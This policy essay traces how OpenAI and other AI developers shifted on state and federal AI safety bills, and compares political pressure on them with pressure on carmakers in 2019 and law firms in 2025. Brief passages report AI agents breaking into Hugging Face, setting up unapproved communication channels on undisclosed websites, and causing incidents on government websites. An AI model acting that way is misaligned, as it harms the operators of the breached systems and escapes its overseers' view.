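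Some supporters of SB 53 said that OpenAI had also put legal pressure on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* mentions reports of legal threats. The best-known complaint came in October 2025 from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had worked for the bill. He said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and demanded his private messages about it. OpenAI answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. That answer explains a subpoena about funding better than a demand for messages about a state bill. If Calvin's description was accurate, a developer put legal pressure on a small group that supported regulation, months before the government seriously penalized Anthropic.

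When Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson called it a critical path toward harmonisation with the federal government "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but the company supported it only after it became law.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI companies from liability for some catastrophes caused by their models. Anthropic opposed it and supported a different bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). SB 3261 would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when a model severely harmed a child. Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield.

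Weeks later OpenAI endorsed SB 315, as WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports, though Anthropic says it was the first developer to do so. The law copies most of its definitions and thresholds from SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act. Unlike those laws, it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

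The company then asked for more at short intervals:

- **3 June.** A day after Trump signed his voluntary framework for testing models, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law based on the state laws. Farrell (2026), in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, presented the plan as a break with the administration.
- **21 August.** It asked California to add to SB 53, so that developers would have to monitor models for break-ins and similar behaviour while still training and evaluating them.
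- **28 August.** It wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on chatbots that act as companions to children.
- **9 September.** It endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864, a bill on the companies that make synthetic DNA, and called for mandatory national rules.

In his September statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports from the few laboratories that build the most capable models, and to leave startups alone. He also wrote that governments should agree when development ought to slow or stop. He endorsed no particular bill in Congress and said only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar, which commits the company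 to little. OpenAI's endorsements of state bills were more specific. AFP, in NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, called them a major pivot because OpenAI had lobbied against some of the same bills.

### How officials responded to OpenAI

Sacks attacked Altman and Amodei together four days after the statement. By then Amodei had called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and Altman had agreed with him. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told their companies that they had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended or "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

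He had made the same charge in 2025, but only against Anthropic. Part of his new argument is stronger, because two companies with most of the market can remove much of a danger by acting voluntarily. But each would have to trust the other to stop, and antitrust law exists to prevent leading competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A law that bound both companies would solve that problem, so they have a reason to ask for one even if they don't want to exclude startups.

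Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious, telling reporters that week that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that this resembled "a bit of a Trojan horse". Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

OpenAI is not known to have lost a contract, a licence or a product over any of this. The FTC inquiry covered OpenAI, but it also covered the rest of the industry and had begun earlier. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the government's irritation with both companies in October, but the officials' specific complaints were about Anthropic. The named politicians who criticised OpenAI were Democrats. Representative Ro Khanna objected to Altman's attitude to AI's harms, and Bores thought that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

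OpenAI is therefore the closest thing to a test of how much a company suffers politically for supporting regulation when it has not also refused a Pentagon contract. The result resembles Anthropic's experience in the autumn of 2025, when it faced harsh words and little else. OpenAI was better protected, though, so the test is far from perfect. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Altman had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and that the Brockmans had given $25 million to him or groups tied to him.

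Views within the White House had also changed. According to the same report, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross had been pushing for more government scrutiny of AI since the spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. Sacks had persuaded Trump to drop a stronger executive order in May, and Wiles and Bessent were unhappy to learn of it afterwards. A company that endorsed regulation had few visible allies in the administration in October 2025. By September 2026, the president still disagreed with such a company, but some of his closest aides agreed with it.

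### Why OpenAI moved

OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and published its federal plan before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in can't have started OpenAI's change of position, though it is the obvious explanation. The company's own explanation is similar. Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

The attack on Hugging Face probably did speed up Lehane's acceptance of state technical reviews. On 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, was still warning states against "policy creep" and arguing that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who he thought could do them better. Eight weeks later he endorsed SB 813, under which California will recognise organisations to carry out technical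 reviews. He repeated that he would rather have Washington do it, but accepted the state's version in the meantime. He also asked for a rule that closely fits July's events, requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development or evaluation. SB 53 may not cover such a break-in, because the critical safety incidents it requires developers to report mostly involve someone being hurt.

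OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unapproved communications. They had also turned a German website into a message board, which company officials had known about for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at the time. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggests that the August request could help show regulators and investors that OpenAI took safety seriously.

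Public opinion also favored caution, since a majority of Americans told pollsters that AI was bad for society. After OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. OpenAI's executives might have concluded that a reputation for caution was worth having, even though the government was punishing the company that had it. There is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

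Laws already in force made the change easier for OpenAI. By July, California, New York and Illinois had laws that the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls essentially a national framework, and OpenAI had to obey them regardless of its public position. SB 813 and AB 1405 had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed them within hours. Anthropic had endorsed both in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. It had also endorsed SB 53 in 2025 before the final vote, when an endorsement could still affect the bill's chances.

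OpenAI's desire for one national standard best explains its positions, because it runs through everything the company wrote from 2024 onwards. In 2024 OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and in 2025 it wanted federal commitments to count as compliance with state law. In 2026 it proposed what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together become a standard Congress can adopt. OpenAI changed its approach after the attempt to ban state laws failed and the states legislated anyway.

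Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators followed the California and New York models "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a de facto national standard. When the bill gained an audit duty, one critic complained to CNHI that it broke a principle settled at the outset, that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. On that account, the industry had been willing to accept SB 53's rules in several states as long as nobody added to them. OpenAI accepted the audit duty. A wish for uniformity cannot explain this part of its behaviour in the spring, since a company that wanted only matching laws would have sided with the associations.

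Bores suspects that OpenAI wants a federal law that strips states of their power. Lehane lent this some support in a July post, where he looked forward to "a single national frontier safety regime". In September he added that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and encouraged states to act until Congress did, but he did not say what should happen to state laws afterwards. Anthropic also published a draft federal bill, in October, that would have overridden state AI laws, and one of its senior policy officials then walked back parts of it. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. The two rivals had ended up with similar positions, and the main dispute was over how strong the federal replacement should be.

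### Whether the endorsed bills were weaker

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the strictest bill, and has since endorsed milder ones. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down and barred some releases, and no frontier safety law that OpenAI has endorsed since goes that far. New York's legislature also first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to look more like SB 53. Illinois drew on the amended version.

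The penalties shrank too. Under SB 1047 they could have reached $30 million or more for repeated violations. The maximum in Illinois is $3 million, according to NetChoice. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

But Illinois's SB 315 is stricter than California's SB 53, which OpenAI had lobbied against a year earlier. SB 315 has the same core duties, plus a higher maximum fine and a yearly audit. If OpenAI had been waiting for weak bills, it would have endorsed California's and fought the one in Illinois.

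The audit was also what the associations disliked most. NetChoice argued that nobody had written the standards an auditor would apply, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits". TechNet thought private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. These objections have some merit, because financial auditors rely on accounting rules that took decades to develop. The law gives the industry some time, since the first audits are not due until 2028. Legislators also amended the bill to specify who may carry out the audits and what they should examine.

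California's two September laws both deal with outside assessment of AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their work, according to Ramos. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to submit a model. Because AB 1405 binds auditors and SB 813 binds no developer, OpenAI gave up little by supporting them. AB 1864 applies to companies that make DNA. Of the four bills that OpenAI backed on 9 September, only SB 1119 would put heavy duties on the company, including age checks, risk assessments, outside audits and parental controls for companion chatbots.

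OpenAI would have lost little if the proposal to extend SB 53 had made its new safeguards compulsory, although the proposal at first seemed more costly to the company. It had already put the safeguards in place, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research, while a competitor without them would have had to catch up. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules might both be necessary and protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made the point about smaller rivals itself in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

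### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google came closest to OpenAI's position without endorsing a bill. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to set standards for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Many executives liked the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk separately told Trump they worried about who would sit on the body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his staff.

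Hassabis's attempt failed, but he appears to have suffered no political harm from it. He took the idea privately to White House officials, some of whom wanted to hear it, and he did not have Google endorse a law in a Democratic state. That was much safer than what Anthropic did in 2025.

Meta opposed regulation more consistently than the other developers. It fought SB 1047, set up committees to influence state elections, and helped stop the industry regulator. Meta has long released models that anyone can download. Once copies are on other people's computers, a developer has more trouble following safety rules that assume it can control its model, so Meta had ample reason to oppose regulation even without fear of Trump.

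Musk is the hardest to classify. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when nearly the whole industry opposed it. In September 2026 he posted "Dario is right" about slowing frontier AI development, and the Associated Press, as relayed in Romanian by Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, listed him with Amodei and Altman among the technology leaders asking for more government oversight. But around the same time he was urging Trump to drop the proposed industry regulator, the only oversight proposal that had reached the president. He may have objected only to its form, which he thought would favour his rivals.

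Microsoft took no well-known position on any of the six bills. In March it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which shows that it would oppose the administration in court when a business partner's interests were at stake. Its silence on state laws therefore probably had more to do with the laws than with fear of the administration.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

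The accord takes the idea of outside audits from Illinois's SB 315 but leaves out the penalty. Google and Meta promised the president audits three months after trade associations had called compulsory audits unworkable. They were willing to do so partly because a company that makes a voluntary promise can choose its own auditor and standards. Signing also earned the president's approval, whereas endorsing SB 315 had offered no such reward. We can therefore infer little about a company's views on regulation from its signature, since refusing would have taken more courage.

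Anthropic soon got into trouble over the accord's subject. Amodei attended the gathering without mentioning that some of his company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published a post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball", one official told Curi. The company said it had briefed the White House and the agencies concerned once it had finished its reviews. The complaint was about Anthropic's failure to disclose the incidents, not its views on law, and supporters of regulation could share it.

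### Who had most reason to stay quiet

The government can hurt some developers much more than others. The table compares the main pressure points, including Anthropic's for reference.

| Company | Federal business | Antitrust | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pentagon award of up to $200 million; classified systems | Lost two monopoly cases brought by the Justice Department | Mostly uses chips it designs itself |
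| Microsoft | Software and cloud services across the government | FTC inquiry into its cloud and AI business | Needs licences for data centres in the Gulf |
| Meta | Little | FTC lost its case in 2025 and appealed | Little |
| xAI | Pentagon award of up to $200 million; classified systems; SpaceX's government work | None of note | Data centre plans in Saudi Arabia |
| OpenAI | Pentagon award of up to $200 million | None of note | Large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates |
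| Anthropic | Under 1 percent of revenue; barred from Pentagon systems | None of note | Lost two models to an export order for 18 days |

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Pentagon gave four American AI companies awards of up to $200 million each in July 2025, and that by May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. These sums are small for any of the companies, but the antitrust cases against Google have larger stakes. Courts found that Google had illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising, and the Justice Department's attitude can affect what the company has to change. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, depends heavily on NASA and the Pentagon.

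Google, Microsoft and Musk had the most to lose, and none of them endorsed any of the laws passed after October 2025. Anthropic, which spoke first, faced no antitrust case, and its Pentagon award was small beside its other sales. This pattern is consistent with fear keeping companies quiet, but it fits other explanations equally well. The companies with the most to lose are also large and diversified, so they have more products that new rules might affect and more experience lobbying through associations. Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024, under a Democratic president who had issued an executive order on AI safety, so it opposed state regulation even without a threat from Trump. OpenAI also weakens the pattern, because its data centre plans and hopes for government business gave it plenty to lose.

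No executive of a frontier developer is known to have said that fear of retaliation kept the company silent. This is weak evidence that companies felt no such fear, because a company too afraid to endorse a bill would also be too afraid to explain why. A company dropping a planned position after the attack on Anthropic would be better evidence of fear, but no such case has come to light.

The risk may grow if companies get the federal system that OpenAI and Anthropic want. Lehane proposed in July that the Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, should lead the evaluation of the most advanced models. On 8 November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If a law made testing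 compulsory, every developer's next product would pass through the centre. A company that criticised the president could then risk a slow review, where it now risks a hostile post, and would find it much harder to prove the reason for the delay.

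## Carmakers in 2019 and law firms in 2025: what punishing a few did to the rest

Anthropic is the only AI developer the Trump administration has punished severely, so we can't tell from the AI industry alone whether punishment keeps other companies quiet. Two disputes in other industries involved more companies. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had sided with California on emissions. In 2025, Trump issued orders against law firms whose lawyers or clients he disliked. In each case, the rest of the industry had to decide whether to do what the targets had done.

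### Four carmakers side with California

The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets California set stricter emission standards for cars than the federal government does. In August 2018 the Trump administration proposed taking that power away, and federal regulators backed freezing emission requirements at 2020 levels through 2026, according to a Reuters report in the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019).

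On 25 July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced their own agreement with California. Their fleets would average nearly 50 miles per gallon by 2026, a target that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Track* (2019) described as a compromise on the Obama-era standards but far beyond what the White House had proposed. The four companies sold about 30 percent of the new cars in the United States. John DeCicco of the University of Michigan, quoted in Sierra Club's *Did California Trump the Clean Car Rollback?*, thought they wanted a deal that would probably survive a change of president. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so a rule that lasts only one administration is of little use to them.

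Officials dismissed the agreement as a publicity stunt. Fortune (2019) reported that the Justice Department suggested in late August that the agreement might have broken antitrust law, and that by 6 September Ford and Honda had confirmed receiving a letter about an inquiry. Lawyers at the Transportation Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also warned California that the deal appeared "inconsistent with federal law". Later that year the Justice Department sent the companies formal demands for information.

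California argued that it had negotiated with each company individually, so the companies had made no agreement with one another that antitrust law could forbid. The Justice Department dropped the inquiry in early February 2020, about five months after it became public (The Japan Times, 2020). The department had not found that the companies broke the law, according to Associated Press' *Administration ends antitrust probe of 4 automakers, Calif*.

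The four companies therefore had legal bills and some months of uncertainty, but no penalty. Governor Newsom said the charges had been a sham meant "to prevent more automakers from joining California" (BNN Bloomberg). He was a party to the dispute, but his claim can be tested because other carmakers were deciding at the time whether to join.

### What the other carmakers did

The White House began lobbying carmakers before the antitrust inquiry. Davenport and Tabuchi (2019) reported in the New York Times on 20 August that a senior Trump adviser had summoned Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and General Motors to a meeting in July and pressed them to stand by the president's plan. They also reported that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join the deal with California. Newsom confirmed this the same day, though the company declined to comment, according to Axios' *Big Auto's rupture with Trump* (2019). *Week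 135*, by NRDC, an environmental group that supported the deal, mentioned a sixth, unnamed carmaker that was also close to joining.

No other carmaker signed in the months after the inquiry opened. In October 2019 General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the lawsuit over California's authority on the administration's side, saying they wanted a single national standard. When California completed the agreements in August 2020, six months after the inquiry ended, Volvo signed along with the original four, but Mercedes-Benz did not.

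Mercedes-Benz is the company most likely to have been scared off by the administration, since Governor Newsom had said publicly that it would join the agreement. But Newsom had an interest in announcing new partners early, and nobody at the company explained the decision at the time. Mercedes-Benz may also have had a commercial reason not to sign. In the autumn of 2019, federal agencies formally revoked California's power to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars. If the courts had upheld that decision, a carmaker outside the agreement would have escaped California's rules, so signing had become less attractive even for a company that did not fear the Justice Department.

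The companies that sided with the Trump administration soon left the lawsuit. General Motors withdrew on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election. Toyota and Stellantis, the company that Fiat Chrysler had become, withdrew in February 2021, after Joe Biden took office. General Motors' factories and product plans can't have changed much in that time, so its position depended at least partly on who was going to run the federal government. It may not have particularly feared Trump, though, and may just have wanted good relations with whichever administration wrote the next rules.

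None of the original four left the agreement while the Justice Department was investigating them, though the inquiry may have stopped others from joining.

### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025 Trump signed executive orders against five large law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. According to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*, Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Susman Godfrey had represented the voting machine company Dominion against Fox News. Each of the other three had employed a lawyer who investigated Trump.

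The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, limited their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure requirement was the most dangerous, because large firms earn their money from companies, many of which sell to the government and could easily change lawyers to protect their contracts. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's customers a year later relied on the same fear of losing federal contracts.

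The administration argued that large firms had helped turn the legal system into a weapon. It had some basis for calling them politically one-sided. A study by Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, found that the top firms overwhelmingly took liberal positions in their Supreme Court briefs from 2018 to 2021 (cited in Reuters, 2025). Muller thought the legality of the orders was "questionable" because they looked like retribution.

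Paul Weiss settled within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that an exodus of clients could have destroyed it. Eight more firms made agreements before Trump had issued an order against them. Together the nine promised $940 million of free work. The other four firms that Trump had issued orders against sued, and four different judges in Washington permanently blocked the orders between early May and late June 2025.

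Four of the five firms under an order fought it, while the eight that settled early had faced only a threat. A firm under an order is already losing clients and can challenge the order in court, whereas a firm that only expects an order has nothing to challenge yet and can still avoid it by settling. Cadwalader settled after learning that Trump might issue an order against it, and its managing partner told staff that "without our clients, there is no Firm". If other industries behave the same way, an administration gets more concessions from companies it threatens than from companies it has already punished.

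However, most large firms neither sued nor settled. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, demanded hiring data from 20 large firms. Only six of those 20 were among the nine that made agreements.

The trial court victories are not final. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the federal appeals court in Washington that it was dropping its appeals. It changed its mind less than 24 hours later, after news reports called the withdrawal a major victory for the firms, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. The court let the appeals continue. At the hearing on 14 May the government's lawyer argued that the president was entitled to decide about security clearances and to investigate discrimination. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that lawyers can't represent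 clients properly "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals" (Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026)). Reuters' *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms* (2026) described the panel as skeptical of the government. The judges gave no date for a decision.

### How much work the large firms dropped

Two news organisations counted how often large firms sued the government before and after the orders. Reuters searched court records for suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, which people use to challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies, and looked for lawyers from the 50 firms with the highest revenue. The Washington Post's *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* counted suits that challenged Trump's executive orders. The numbers of suits in the table are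 calculated from the percentages each organisation published.

| Count | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters: suits brought by the top 50 firms | Almost 9 percent of 3,400 over four years, or about 38 every six months | About 3 percent of 865 in roughly six months, or about 26 |
| The Washington Post: suits brought by large firms, January to mid-September | Roughly 75 percent of fewer than 100, so fewer than 75 | 15 percent of nearly 400, so just under 60 |

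The percentages make the large firms' retreat look larger than it was. Far more people were suing the government in 2025, so these firms' share would have dropped sharply even if they had filed as many cases as before. The number of cases they filed may have barely fallen on the Post's figures, and it fell by about a third on Reuters' figures. The change was mainly that the large firms didn't respond to the new demand, so smaller firms and nonprofit groups had to take most of it.

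Still, some firms clearly did withdraw. Reuters found that 20 of the 100 highest-earning firms had sued the first Trump administration but had filed no similar case against the second. Goodwin Procter joined 15 such suits in the first term, five of them in its opening months, but had joined none in the second term by the end of July 2025. Of the 33 advocacy groups that answered Reuters' questions, at least a dozen said that firms had already backed away from helping them, but none would name the firms because they might need their help later.

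Some firms kept helping but avoided being named, so counts based on court records miss their work. One firm told Reuters that it still did research and worked on briefs for groups suing the administration, but would no longer put its name on the court filings. At least three firms agreed to help a Washington group called DC Appleseed only if it kept their names secret, a condition its director had never seen in at least 1,000 such agreements.

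The firms' court victories did little to reverse the retreat at first. All four had won by the end of June 2025, yet the Post's count, which runs to mid-September, still shows large firms in only 15 percent of the cases. Steven Banks, who resigned as head of pro bono work at Paul Weiss after the firm settled, told Reuters that "win or lose in court, the actions of the president are accomplishing their goal".

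By late 2026, many firms were again putting their names to cases from the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights, which had struggled to find firms in 2025, according to the center's Michael Lukens. In Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape*, he called 2026 "not a complete return to normal", and some firms still offered only to ghostwrite. The head of pro bono work at one large firm agreed that the orders had frightened firms but said that fear didn't "explain the whole story". Large firms now employ more corporate lawyers and fewer litigators, and a surge in immigration arrests was taking up the time of the litigators they had.

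Milbank and Skadden both made agreements with Trump in the spring of 2025, but by July both had joined lawsuits against his administration. By June, at least 11 companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were reportedly moving legal work from firms that had settled to firms that had fought. Dozens of lawyers also left the firms that had settled, some of them for firms that had fought. Anthropic benefited similarly in March 2026, when consumers downloaded Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In both cases the benefit went to companies that had publicly refused the government, and firms that quietly kept taking unpopular cases gained nothing extra.

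### When companies support rules on their own industry

Political scientists who study why companies support regulation mostly start from commercial interest, and they have tested their ideas mainly on environmental rules. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Amanda Kennard argues that some companies support costly climate regulation because they expect it to hurt their competitors more, a form of raising rivals' costs. Sacks's charge against Anthropic rested on the same idea, but Kennard uses it to explain companies' behaviour and does not suggest that they are exaggerating the problem.

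Jonas Meckling argued in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) that a company's position on a rule also depends on how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company opposes a costly rule that seems unlikely to pass. If the rule seems likely to pass, the same company may hedge by joining the negotiations to make it cheaper and more uniform.

The four carmakers are a good example of hedging as Meckling describes it. They faced a state determined to regulate them and a federal government that might change hands within 18 months, and they accepted the state's authority in return for slightly weaker targets. OpenAI's support for matching state laws in 2026 looks much the same.

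Kennard's theory fits the carmakers less well. Toyota was the leading maker of hybrid cars, so strict limits should have hurt it less than most of its rivals, but it sided with the federal government. Ford, which earned much of its profit from large pickup trucks, sided with California. Relative cost may explain part of what they did, but each company also made its own judgement about how long the administration's policy would last and how much conflict with the White House it could withstand. Neither study was designed to measure retaliation. If fear keeps companies silent, a study that infers their interests from their public positions will mistake some of that silence for a lack of interest.

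### What carries over to AI developers

The law firms gave in more than the carmakers or the AI developers did, and commercial interest is probably a large part of the reason. Free work for immigrants earns a law firm goodwill and helps it recruit, but it brings in no fees and can drive away paying clients. The carmakers wanted the certainty that California offered, and OpenAI wanted uniform rules. It is harder to frighten a company off a position that also helps its business. For safety rules that no developer would profit from, such as the shutdown requirement and the limits on release in SB 1047, the law firms are the better guide to how companies would respond to political pressure.

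A company can depend on the government directly, through its own federal sales, or indirectly, through its customers' federal contracts. Direct federal sales are a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and they mattered less to most law firms than their corporate clients did. But the law firms show how much damage an administration can do through those clients, and every frontier developer that sells to large businesses has customers with federal contracts. Judge Lin blocked the broadest version of that threat against Anthropic. The government can still put informal pressure on customers, as when officials asked companies about their use of Claude.

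There are so few frontier developers that an administration can watch all of them. When one of five developers endorses a bill, everyone in the industry knows, whereas a law firm can decline a case with hardly anyone noticing. However, each developer is also harder to replace. The government could do without Jenner & Block, but within months of calling Anthropic a security risk, officials were discussing the use of its Mythos model.

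The carmakers also had less time to wait than the AI developers do. When Ford and the others signed in July 2019, they faced at least 18 more months of the Trump administration and could hope it would end then. Anthropic was certain to face another 40 months when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law firms had faced about 46 in March of that year. A longer wait makes settling more attractive, which may be one reason so many law firms settled when none of the four carmakers did. For the same reason, if a quiet developer changes its position, as General Motors did, it will most likely do so after the 2028 election. A developer's silence today, or its sudden enthusiasm for regulation under a new president, is therefore weak evidence of its views.

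The law firms have done better in court than Anthropic. Perkins Coie won a temporary block on part of its order within a week and a permanent ruling in less than two months. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first relief and six months for a final judgment in California, then lost its other case in Washington. If four law firms' quick and complete victories didn't bring the others back within months, Anthropic's partial victory shouldn't have reassured its competitors much. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law that spring anyway, when Anthropic had only a preliminary order in its favour.

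The antitrust inquiry is the least applicable precedent for AI companies. American law generally protects companies that ask a legislature for a rule, even when competitors ask together, so endorsing a bill gives the Justice Department little to investigate. An agreement among developers to slow down, of the kind Amodei proposed in September 2026, would be much more exposed to antitrust action. Its members could not use the carmakers' defence that each had dealt with the state separately.

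A developer that is afraid could also help without being named, as some law firms did. It could send legislators technical advice on a bill, or tell a governor's staff in private that it can live with the costs. This would improve the law without showing up in a count of endorsements, but it would do little to weaken the industry's united front.
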